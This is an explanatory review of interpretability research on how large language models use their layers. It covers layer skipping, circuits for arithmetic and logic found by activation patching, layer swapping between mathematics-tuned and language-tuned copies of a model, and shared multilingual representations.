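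Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, and almost none on future tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers were still about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token, so they seem to contribute to that prediction without building much on each other.

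Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads predictions off intermediate hidden states. From about the middle layer onward, these predictions moved quickly towards the model's final prediction, and their five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final top five. The researchers conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the current token.

Refining can still decide the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in multiple-choice tasks, the valid options reach the top of the model's ranking in the first half of its layers, and the model chooses between them later. To check this in Pythia 6.9B, the researchers copied a hidden state from a question about sentiment into an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they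 copied it at a later one.

A late layer can therefore be critical for mathematics, as layer 23 is in Qwen 2.5 7B, without computing anything that later tokens retrieve through attention. Such a layer may help choose the next digit. In normal use, a wrong digit would affect every later step, but the test on future tokens excludes this effect because both runs use the same text.

The design of a transformer also limits how late layers can affect future tokens. What layer 60 adds at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in layers 61 to 79, so layer 60 would have fewer ways than an earlier layer to influence future predictions even if training had made its results useful. This is only part of the explanation, because skipping a late layer also had little effect on the layers that could still have used its output.

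### Other models, and ten problems

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, as did the instruction-tuned 70B model. In the conference version of their paper, Csordás and colleagues also studied the OLMo 2 models and reached the same conclusions. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3 and different in the largest Qwen model, which has 32 billion weights. Its early layers made little use of what the others had computed at earlier tokens. From around layer 40 of 64, layers drew on nearly everything computed before, and a single layer collected most of it.

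Many of these figures come from only ten GSM8K problems. The general pattern is unlikely to be an accident, because ten problems contain many tokens and the results are similar across models. But a sample this small can easily miss rare computations. If only 5% of problems needed a particular late layer, a random set of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time, and taking the maximum over those ten would not show that the layer was needed.

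### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model combines several results in a single pass, each step has to run in a later layer than the step it depends on. Longer calculations should then extend into later layers.

For individual problems, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average hidden state from GSM8K and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. This shows whether the answer still depends on information from that token at that layer. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle layers, and numbers used in later steps did not stay important for more layers than those used in earlier steps. The results were less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but the second half of the layers again contributed little.

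They then compared many problems using a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on future tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score rises if later layers become more important. It stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH and across questions from MQuAKE, a dataset in which each question requires a known number of facts, or "hops". The smaller Llama and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result, although the Qwen models used more of their layers than Llama did.

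The depth score could easily fail to show a modest change. Suppose each of the first 40 layers has an effect of 1 and each of the last 40 has an effect of 0.1. The score is then 24.1. If harder problems raised the effect of layers 41 to 45 to 1, the score would rise only to 25.9. With 20 problems at each level, a shift of less than two layers could be hard to tell from chance. The result is therefore better evidence against a large shift towards late layers than against any use of extra depth.

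*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applies similar measures to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One measure is the layer where contributions switch from weakening the stream to strengthening it, which the table gives for three tasks of increasing difficulty. The distilled models were trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

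| Model | Number of layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Distilled 14B | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Distilled 32B | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more of their depth for harder tasks. The table mostly supports this for mathematics, since models rarely use more depth on AIME contest problems than on GSM8K school problems. However, the switch usually comes three or four layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. This could be because GSM8K requires calculation, or just because mathematical text differs from everyday prose.

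Measures based on the logit lens do not show the same rise. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the prediction comes close to the final one at layer 60 on HellaSwag, layer 57 on GSM8K and layer 59 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can also be unstable. For the distilled 1.5B model, the same measure gives layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model computes things that a shallower one does not. They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's hidden state from the small one's. If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the small model's hidden states should predict those layers poorly.

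Layers matched best when they were at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds roughly to layer 24 of 48. This suggests that the deeper model takes smaller steps through much the same process. It also supports using relative depth to compare models within a family, although the critical layers for mathematics show that relative depth can mislead between families.

The evidence comes from one pair of models, because training the 1,344 maps took 80 GPU-days. A linear map also captures whatever makes up most of the hidden state, so a small computation that only the large model performs, and only on some problems, would hardly change the average error.

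*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from how prediction error, or loss, changes with depth. It finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and proposes that this happens because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors instead of building on each other's results. This may be true of most layers and most text, but a layer whose removal destroys arithmetic clearly does work that the other layers can't replace.

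Training can change how much a model uses its late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models with middle layers added during training use their depth better than ordinary models.

### Word patterns in the middle layers

The tests on Llama show where later computation depends on earlier layers, but not what kind of information those layers provide. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for general rules in the hidden states of five models: Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

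Their test used patterns of repeated words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA but have no words in common. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of another. The researchers used one set of words to train a linear classifier to identify the pattern from what a single layer added to the stream. They then tested it on a different set, so a classifier that had learned only to recognise particular words would fail.

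Middle layers gave the highest accuracy. At about the same depth, the identity of the last word became harder to recover, and hidden states for the same pattern in different words became more alike. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that middle layers turn information about particular words into rules that also apply to other words.

The six patterns form three pairs that differ only in the fourth word, such as ABBA and ABBB. A classifier that recognised only the three visible words of the last example would be right half the time, compared with 17% from guessing. Only accuracy above 50% shows that a layer carries the whole rule. Even then, the model may not use that information. Completing a word pattern is also much simpler than solving a GSM8K problem.

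Zhang and colleagues applied the measure $D(s,l)$ to GSM8K to test whether later layers use the output of the middle layers. They skipped each layer, either for the whole problem or only while the model processed the question. They also subtracted a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer. In all these tests, the middle layers tended to have the largest effects. Since skipping a layer only while the model processed the question still changed the later calculations, the middle layers must add information about the question that the model uses while it answers.

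Zhang and colleagues also ranked attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or preserve it. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every generated token, and estimated how well the lengths for a pair of heads predicted the pair's lengths at the next token. A head counted as combining information if much of the prediction required both heads together, and as preserving it if either head alone was enough. Combining heads were most common in the middle layers. Removing them first lowered GSM8K accuracy faster than removing preserving heads first, and usually faster than removing heads at random.

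The labels "combining" and "preserving" are speculative, because the length of an output doesn't indicate its content and the ranking came from only ten GSM8K questions. The accuracy results are more convincing, because the ranking predicted which heads the model's accuracy depended on most. But the researchers measured accuracy only on GSM8K, so these heads may be important for all written answers, not just for reasoning.

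The combining heads are also only loosely "in the middle". In Qwen3 4B and 14B, they are most common between the early and middle layers. In Llama they alternate with preserving heads, and in Gemma they are spread more widely. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as the same pattern because combining heads are not most common in the outermost layers of any of these models, but very different arrangements could meet that condition.

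### Using the same layers for every written step

Both studies find that later computation depends most on layers before the end of the stack, though they don't put the boundary in exactly the same place. Zhang and colleagues did not compare easy problems with hard ones, so their results are compatible with a fixed use of depth, in which the same middle layers extract the useful relations from every problem.

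Writing out steps gives a model a way to solve longer problems without using more layers. In the GSM8K example about Natalia's clips, the model first has to halve 48 and then add 48 and 24. Before it writes the first result, the middle layers can combine "48" and "half", and the later layers can produce "24". After the model writes 24, that number enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the same middle layers can combine it with 48 for the addition.

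If the model didn't write out the first step, it would have to do both steps in one pass. If the 24 became available only at layer 40, and the layers that can add were layers 30 to 35, the model would need a second set of layers that can add, above layer 40. When it writes out its steps, the model can reuse the same layers for each one, so a ten-step solution need not reach higher layers than a two-step one.

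Csordás and colleagues describe written reasoning as a way to move this kind of step-by-step composition out of the residual stream and into the text. One drawback is that the model has to turn a rich hidden state into a few discrete symbols. Another is that it tends to write out only the kinds of steps found in its training text, and people rarely write out every operation in a sum.

The distilled models fit this account. Training on long written solutions made them better at reasoning, but their layers' contributions still switched from weakening to strengthening the residual stream at about the same depth as before. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to longer reasoning in the text rather than to deeper computation for each token.

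Written steps could also explain the flat depth scores on MATH, where a harder problem may just need a longer solution. They don't explain the MQuAKE scores well, because MQuAKE answers are too short to include intermediate steps. Pooling several answer tokens may have hidden a difference on MQuAKE. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the first token of a recalled fact needs more layers than the rest. For example, choosing "New" as the start of "New York City" is harder than continuing with "York".

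### Family stories with a one-word answer

If writing out steps makes extra depth unnecessary, differences in depth should appear when the model can't write any. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) with short stories about families. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one token, "daughter". The stories had up to ten hops, with 100 stories of each length.

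Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token before the answer. In most of the smaller models, the correct relation began to appear at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a reasoning version of Phi-4, it appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

They also traced how information moves between tokens by changing one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restoring the original hidden state at a single token and layer. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, later layers still have to read the information from that token. If it no longer does, the information has already moved to other tokens.

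In longer stories, the information generally moved on at an earlier layer, so the models spread the work over more layers partly by starting earlier. The depth score used for Llama rises only when importance shifts towards later layers, so an earlier start would not raise it and could even lower it.

This is the best evidence that models' use of depth is not completely fixed, but the effect is limited in ordinary pretrained models. The tracing used at most 30 stories per setting, and some patterns disappeared in stories with more varied relations. The logit lens also shows only when an answer becomes readable, which may be after the model has computed it.

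Curth and colleagues found clearer differences after training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. When they trained all the weights, the models, especially the larger ones, solved longer stories at later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and could handle longer stories. Their answers appeared at about the same layer for every story length, although information still moved between tokens over a wider range of layers in longer stories.

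Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model has fewer layers available for hard problems because it needs some of them for other work, such as combining word fragments. Consistent with this, small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic alone did use more layers for later steps, especially if they were not also trained to predict the questions. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic had little effect, changing only how the model processed the last one or two tokens before the answer.

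## Circuits for arithmetic and propositional logic

Researchers look for the parts of a model's layers that a calculation depends on. These parts form a circuit, a small set of attention heads, feed-forward networks or single neurons that together carry out a task. In the circuits found for sums and simple deductions, some layers gather the relevant information and later layers use it to choose an answer. This is one reason layer order could matter, although these problems are much simpler than those in GSM8K.

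### Activation patching

Most of this work relies on activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts with different answers, copy an internal value from the first run into the second, and check whether the model's output shifts towards the first prompt's answer. If copying the output of one feed-forward network from "11 + 17 =" into "5 + 8 =" makes the model favour 28 over 13, that output must carry information about the first sum.

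Patching usually disturbs a model less than skipping does, because the later layers receive a value that occurs on a real prompt. If the two prompts differ in only one respect, patching also shows what kind of information a component carries.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured the effect of a patch as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

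Here $r$ is the answer to the prompt that supplies the value, and $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that receives it. $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the patch. If the patch raises the probability of 28 from 1% to 5% and lowers the probability of 13 from 60% to 30%, the effect is ½(4 + 1) = 2.5. Because the changes are relative, an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% also counts as large, even though the model would still almost never write that number.

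The result depends on whether researchers copy a single layer's contribution or the whole hidden state. The hidden state at layer 25 contains everything the earlier layers added, so copying it can transfer an answer computed at layer 10. Copying the last token's hidden state from the final layer always transfers the answer, because the model makes its prediction from that state alone.

### One sum in GPT-J

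Stolfo and colleagues applied this method to GPT-J, a 2021 model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. At the last token of an arithmetic question, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from the feed-forward networks around layer 20.

To separate the parts of the model that carry the operands (the numbers to be added) from those that carry the result, the researchers paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying an operand from one sum into the other still disturbs the calculation, but copying the result should change nothing. The attention layers with the largest effects were the same as before, while the effect of the feed-forward networks around layer 20 fell sharply. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last token, and these later feed-forward networks seem to supply the result.

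Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced the calculation in more detail, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that GPT-J represents a number $a$ approximately as a combination of nine values, which are $a$ itself and

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every $T$ steps. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 45 on the circle with $T = 10$, 27 is at 0.7 of a turn and 45 is at 0.5. Their sum is 1.2 turns, which ends at 0.2, the position of numbers ending in 2. On the circle with $T = 100$, the sum is 0.27 + 0.45 = 0.72 of a turn, the position of numbers ending in 72. All four circles repeat after 100, so only the plain value $a$ distinguishes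 72 from 172.

| Step in 27 + 45 | Main parts involved | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Represent 27 and 45 at their own tokens | Layer 0 | 0 |
| Copy both numbers to the last token | A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | 0.32–0.50 |
| Build a representation of 72 | Feed-forward networks in layers 14–18 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Raise the score of the token "72" | Feed-forward networks in layers 19–27 and a few heads | 0.68–0.96 |

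Few heads take part. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads reproduced 84% of the effect of patching all of them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced an operand's hidden state with an approximation built from the nine values. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state. The approximation worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably uses other information for that task. They could not identify how the feed-forward networks combine the angles. The networks may use the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, but the researchers did not find this calculation in the model.

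### Calculating a number and copying one

Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether the same parts of GPT-J matter when the model only has to copy a number. Copying might be all that the critical layers in Qwen and Llama do. The test questions state how many Paul has of each of two kinds of object, then ask how many he has of one kind.

The feed-forward networks in the second half of the model, acting at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all feed-forward networks, on a logarithmic scale, when the model computed sums. Their share was 8.7% when it retrieved a number and 4.2% when it recalled a fact. Retrieving a number also gives a numeric answer, so the larger share for sums means these networks do more than put a number into the answer.

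Sums and number retrieval also used largely different parts of the network. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared half of their 400 most important output dimensions in layer 19, while sums and number retrieval shared only 22–23%, against about 10% expected by chance. This control covers an old model and very short questions, and nobody has shown that the result also holds for layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B.

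### Many small rules in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar route in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. For "226 − 68 =", a head in layer 2 copies the minus sign to the last token, a head in layer 15 copies 68, and a head in layer 16 copies 226. From layer 16 onwards, at a relative depth of 0.50, feed-forward networks raise the score of the correct answer, 158. Starting at that layer, simple classifiers could also extract the correct answer from the last token's hidden state.

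The answer becomes readable at a similar depth in Llama 3 70B (layer 39 of 80) and Pythia 6.9B (layer 14 of 32), and somewhat later in GPT-J (layer 17 of 28).

To test the whole circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values. The circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 (every component replaced by averages) to 1 (the intact model). Faithfulness compares the score of the correct number with the highest score of any token, so 0.96 does not mean 96% accuracy. If the correct number scores 19 and a wrong one 20, the ratio is 0.95, but the model writes the wrong number. This version of the circuit kept all the feed-forward networks, so the result mainly shows that few attention heads are necessary. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

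Nikankin and colleagues then found that many single neurons respond to simple patterns. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those numbers. If a second neuron favoured results between 140 and 160 and a third favoured results ending in 8, only 158 would get all three increases. They call this combination of simple rules a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer most of the sums correctly.

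This account and the clock account may describe parts of the same process, since the response of a neuron that detects numbers ending in 8 also repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that their algorithm may be one of several that a model uses together. Their evidence for it is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J.

The two accounts have different implications for layer order. If neurons in different layers respond directly to the operands, their contributions add up, and the order of the layers hardly matters. If layers 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum that layers 19 to 27 need, swapping the two groups should make the answer wrong. Order also matters somewhat in the bag of heuristics account, because some neurons respond to one operand and produce information that later layers use.

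### A possible reason for Llama's critical layers

The head that fetches the second operand is in layer 15, one of the two critical layers for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Without this head, 68 may never reach the last token, where the model produces the answer. This could explain why blocking the last token's attention in layer 15 hurt performance so much in *All for One*.

Layer 18, the other critical layer, comes after both operands have arrived. Nepal and colleagues found that its feed-forward network mattered far more than its attention, which is consistent with the layer helping to form the result.

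This doesn't fully explain the critical layers. The feed-forward network in layer 15 also mattered, so the layer probably does more than fetch a number. The circuit also doesn't explain why layer 18 should be more important than layers 17 or 19. Finally, Nikankin and colleagues traced bare sums in Llama 3, while the removal experiments used word problems in Llama 3.1.

### One deduction in Gemma 2 and Mistral

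In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied a small problem in propositional logic, which deals with statements that are either true or false. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A and D are true, B is false, and the task is to find the truth value of C. After seeing a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof, which here begins "A is true".

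To write the first letter of the proof, the model has to find the rule about C, work out that C depends on A or B, and find that A is true. If the question were about E, the proof would begin with D. The researchers therefore patched values between the two versions of the question and measured whether the model switched between A and D.

The important attention heads fell into four groups. The table gives their layers, with relative depth in brackets, for Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) and Mistral 7B (32 layers).

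| What the heads do | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule about C | 19–23 (0.45–0.55) | 9–14 (0.28–0.44) |
| Move this information to the last token | 20–24 (0.48–0.57) | 13–15 (0.41–0.47) |
| Find the relevant fact | 24–26 (0.57–0.62) | 14–16 (0.44–0.50) |
| Choose the first letter of the proof | 28–30 (0.67–0.71) | 17–19 (0.53–0.59) |

In Gemma, a head in layer 19 at the token "C" in the question puts more than 85% of its attention on the "C" at the end of the matching rule. A head in layer 23 then moves information from the question to the last token before the answer. From that token, a head in layer 26 puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence "A is true", and a head in layer 30 puts about 80% on the letter A.

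To measure how much the circuit explains, Hong and colleagues let only its 13 heads respond to the real question and fixed the output of every other head at its value for the question about E. The model still preferred A over D 94% as strongly as the intact model did. In Mistral, the figure was 98%. Leaving any one of the four groups out of Gemma's circuit made the test fail. Without the heads that find the rule or choose the letter, the model preferred D about as strongly as it had preferred A.

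The test shows that these heads can switch the model from one answer to the other, but they don't account for 94% of the reasoning. The two questions share rules, facts and worked examples, so the fixed heads still supplied everything the questions have in common. The feed-forward networks also ran normally throughout. The test covers only the first letter of a one-step proof, and even the intact models wrote a correct proof only some of the time, about 83% for Gemma and 70% for Mistral.

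When the researchers patched Gemma's feed-forward networks individually, only the first had much effect, whereas in arithmetic they mattered most. This is probably because the first letter of the proof is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find it. The result of a sum usually isn't in the prompt, so the model has to produce a new number.

Gemma 2 9B and Mistral later reuse some of the same heads to write out the rule. This is consistent with the idea that written reasoning lets a model reuse the same layers for each step. The larger Gemma 2 27B has heads of the same four kinds but relies less on a fixed sequence, because some of the heads that find the fact also affect the answer directly. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or".

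A model can solve this kind of problem without keeping the steps apart. Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on the same kind of problem, and it reached 100% accuracy while mixing the steps. It had already formed part of the answer by its second layer.

### Failures caused by a change of wording

A circuit found on a simple problem may explain little about how the same model fails on a word problem. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed the names in GSM8K problems or the format of the numbers, such as writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Answers went from right to wrong on 29% to 45% of the problems.

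For 60 of these failures in each model, the researchers copied hidden states from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time. They counted a failure as repaired if patching any one layer restored the correct answer.

| Model | Failures repaired by patching | By removing one attention part | By removing one feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 60 | – | 46 of 60 |
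| Mistral 7B | 3 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The researchers conclude that these failures arise in a narrow part of Llama but across many layers of the other two models. If so, Mistral's compact logic circuit doesn't imply that its errors on word problems come from an equally small part of the model.

However, the zero for Qwen is surprising, because replacing the hidden states of all the changed words in an early layer would give the model almost the original problem, which it had solved. The researchers say they focused on the answer token, so they may have missed differences at earlier tokens or earlier steps of the solution. Rewording a number can also change its token count, which makes it harder to match positions between the two versions.

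Removing parts of layers repaired many failures in all three models, so even in Qwen a wrong answer can depend on a single layer's contribution. But with dozens of parts to try removing, some repairs may be due to chance, because any disturbance can change an uncertain answer. A useful comparison would be with the number of correct answers that the same removals spoil.

Llama's failures were also slightly easier to repair by other means. Adding an average correction to the hidden states repaired 12% of them, compared with 7% in Qwen and 5% in Mistral. Fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 of Llama repaired 11%. These layers come well before the ones that fetch the operands for a sum, so new wording may cause failures in different layers from those that do the calculation.

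### A tic-tac-toe move that appears late

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tested patching on a game with known best moves. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to play tic-tac-toe and then made 100 pairs of boards. The boards in a pair differed only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces, but this changed the best move.

They copied the hidden state at the answer position from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28 (relative depth 0.89), the model then played the other board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. When the hidden state came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move 12 times. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 (relative depths 0.46 to 0.75) had no effect.

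Nagar and Tan conclude that the model makes its decision in the late layers. The results show more directly that information about the best move reaches the answer position after layer 21. The middle layers could have worked out the move at the tokens that describe the board, which a patch at the answer position doesn't change. The patch also copied the whole hidden state, so it doesn't show that layer 25 itself chose the move. Patching the board tokens as well would show whether the middle layers help choose it.

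### What circuits predict about layer order

The arithmetic circuits may explain why some changes in layer order should do more harm than others. In GPT-J, reversing layers 9 to 18 would make most of the networks that combine the operands run before the heads that fetch them, so the sum would probably be wrong. Swapping two neighbouring layers that both fetch operands should do much less harm. In Llama 3 8B, the main fetching heads copy each number directly from its own token, so they don't depend on each other's output. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that reversing Llama 2's middle layers did more damage than shuffling them.

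Layers in the logic circuit may also be able to compensate for each other. Gemma's heads that find the rule are spread across layers 19, 21, 22 and 23, so the circuit might still work if one of them were removed, but it fails when all of them are removed.

Factual questions may tolerate changes to the middle layers partly because much of the recall happens in earlier layers. When Stolfo and colleagues patched activations in GPT-J on such questions, the largest effects came from early feed-forward networks at the subject's name. Most reordering experiments leave the first layers in place, so models could still answer factual questions even if recall, too, requires layers to run in a particular order.

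These explanations don't yet extend to long problems. GPT-J solved fewer than 10% of questions with three operands, so Stolfo and colleagues studied such questions by fine-tuning a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B. Its accuracy rose to about 40%, and its middle-to-late feed-forward networks became important at the last token only after this training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found that a small transformer trained on a symbolic task with several steps stores intermediate results at particular tokens, and that its depth limits how many steps it can take. A long calculation may therefore depend on both where the model stores its results and the order of its layers.

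None of these studies rearranged the layers to check whether the circuit still worked. An experiment could swap two layers whose important heads do the same job and, separately, two layers equally far apart where the later one depends on the earlier one's output. If order matters, the second swap should lower accuracy on sums or deductions much more than the first, while both should have similar effects on a task that doesn't use the circuit.

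## Exchanging layers between a mathematics-tuned and a language-tuned model

Researchers can also build a new model from the layers of two fine-tuned copies of the same model. Suppose one copy was fine-tuned on English mathematics and contributes only its middle layers. If the new model gains most of the skill that copy acquired, the fine-tuning must have stored much of that skill in those layers.

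In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) exchanged layers between a mathematics-tuned and a language-tuned model to improve mathematical performance in languages with few mathematics problems to train on.

### Building one model from two

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. They trained some copies on English math word problems and others on general tasks, such as translation and question answering, in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. The general tasks included no mathematics. They kept the three best mathematics copies and the three best copies for each language, which gave nine pairs per language.

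To decide which layers to exchange, the researchers checked which weights each kind of training had changed. Mathematics training left the first 16 layers largely unchanged and altered both attention and feed-forward weights in the second half. Language training mostly changed attention weights in the first and last few layers. When the researchers then undid the mathematics training in the first five and last two layers, the mathematics-tuned copies kept their improvement.

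If $\Delta_l$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights of layer $l$, the combined model has the weights

$$W_l = \begin{cases} W_l^{\text{base}} + \Delta_l^{\text{language}} & \text{in the outer layers} \\ W_l^{\text{base}} + \Delta_l^{\text{maths}} & \text{in the middle layers} \end{cases}$$

The exchange tests which changes from fine-tuning are needed in the combined model. Every layer stays in its original position, so the results don't show whether layer order matters.

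The best results came from taking the first three to five layers and up to two of the last layers from the language copy. When the language copy supplies the first five and last two, the mathematics copy supplies layers 5 to 29, at relative depths of 0.16 to 0.91, so the "middle" here is most of the model.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tried averaging the two copies' weights in the layers next to each border, but this made no measurable difference. They suggest that the copies had trained too briefly for their hidden states to diverge much.

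### Results in four languages

MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems that people translated into other languages. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Ordinary merging averages all the weights of the two copies. The last column uses the choice of layers that scored best on the test itself.

| Language | Original model | Language copy | Mathematics copy | Ordinary merging | Layer exchange, default | Layer exchange, best |
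|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Exchanging layers beat both copies in Swahili and Telugu. In Japanese it did worse than the mathematics copy alone, and in Bengali it did slightly better than that copy only with the best choice of layers. The paper's abstract reports a 10% advantage over the separate copies and other merging methods, but by the averages in the table, the best choice of layers gained only about 5% over the mathematics copy and 8% over ordinary merging. With 250 problems, a single model's score has a standard error of about 3 points.

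For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also tried TIES-merging, which removes conflicting changes before combining the copies. It averaged 29.5%, no better than ordinary merging. Training one copy on both sets of examples averaged 32.1%, about the same as exchanging layers. The best model made by exchanging layers reached 37.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best jointly trained model. However, the former was chosen from nine pairs and several layer choices, and the latter from three selected runs.

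### A shared space across languages

The mathematics copy improved in all four languages, even though its extra training was in English. So Swahili text must produce hidden states that layers tuned on English problems can use.

In this kind of shared space, sentences with the same meaning have similar hidden states at the same layer, whatever their language. The shared space in the Llama 2 experiments was of a different kind, in which layers at different depths could use each other's output. A model could have one property without the other, for example if all its layers used one format but kept each language in separate dimensions.

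In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for such a space in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one test, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The researchers used the logit lens to read a prediction at every layer. In the 80-layer model, neither the English nor the Chinese word was likely in the first half. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more likely than the Chinese word, which became the more likely of the two only in the last ten layers.

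Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so the model may not translate everything into English first. Until about layer 70, the hidden states aligned only weakly with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens, so the logit lens could not show most of their content. The evidence comes from simple prompts with one-word answers.

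Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the hidden states of whole sentences. They computed the cosine similarity between 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. This removes the background similarity that made the Llama 2 matrices hard to interpret.

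Translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages. In Baichuan-2, the representations of English text passed through a stage where they were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM had no dominant language in its middle layers, so a shared space doesn't have to be built around English.

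Wu and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic. The hidden states for "5+3" were more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value. To test whether models use this shared format, the researchers gave Llama models the start of an equation, such as "4=1+", and added the difference between the English words "two" and "three" to the hidden state. The models then wrote 2 instead of 3 and added "+1" to keep the equation true. When the added difference was scaled to the best strength, this worked on more than 90% of 846 sums.

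This is better evidence than similarity alone, because an English direction changed a calculation written in digits. But the interventions were at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, which are late layers in 32-layer models.

### Four sentences in Qwen3.5-27B

A smaller comparison illustrates the same idea in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a blog post from March, Ng (2026) compared a sentence about photosynthesis, a line of poetry about the moon, and a Chinese translation of each. Averaged over the model's 64 layers, cosine similarity was 0.920 for translations, 0.882 for different sentences in the same language, and 0.835 for sentences that differed in both content and language.

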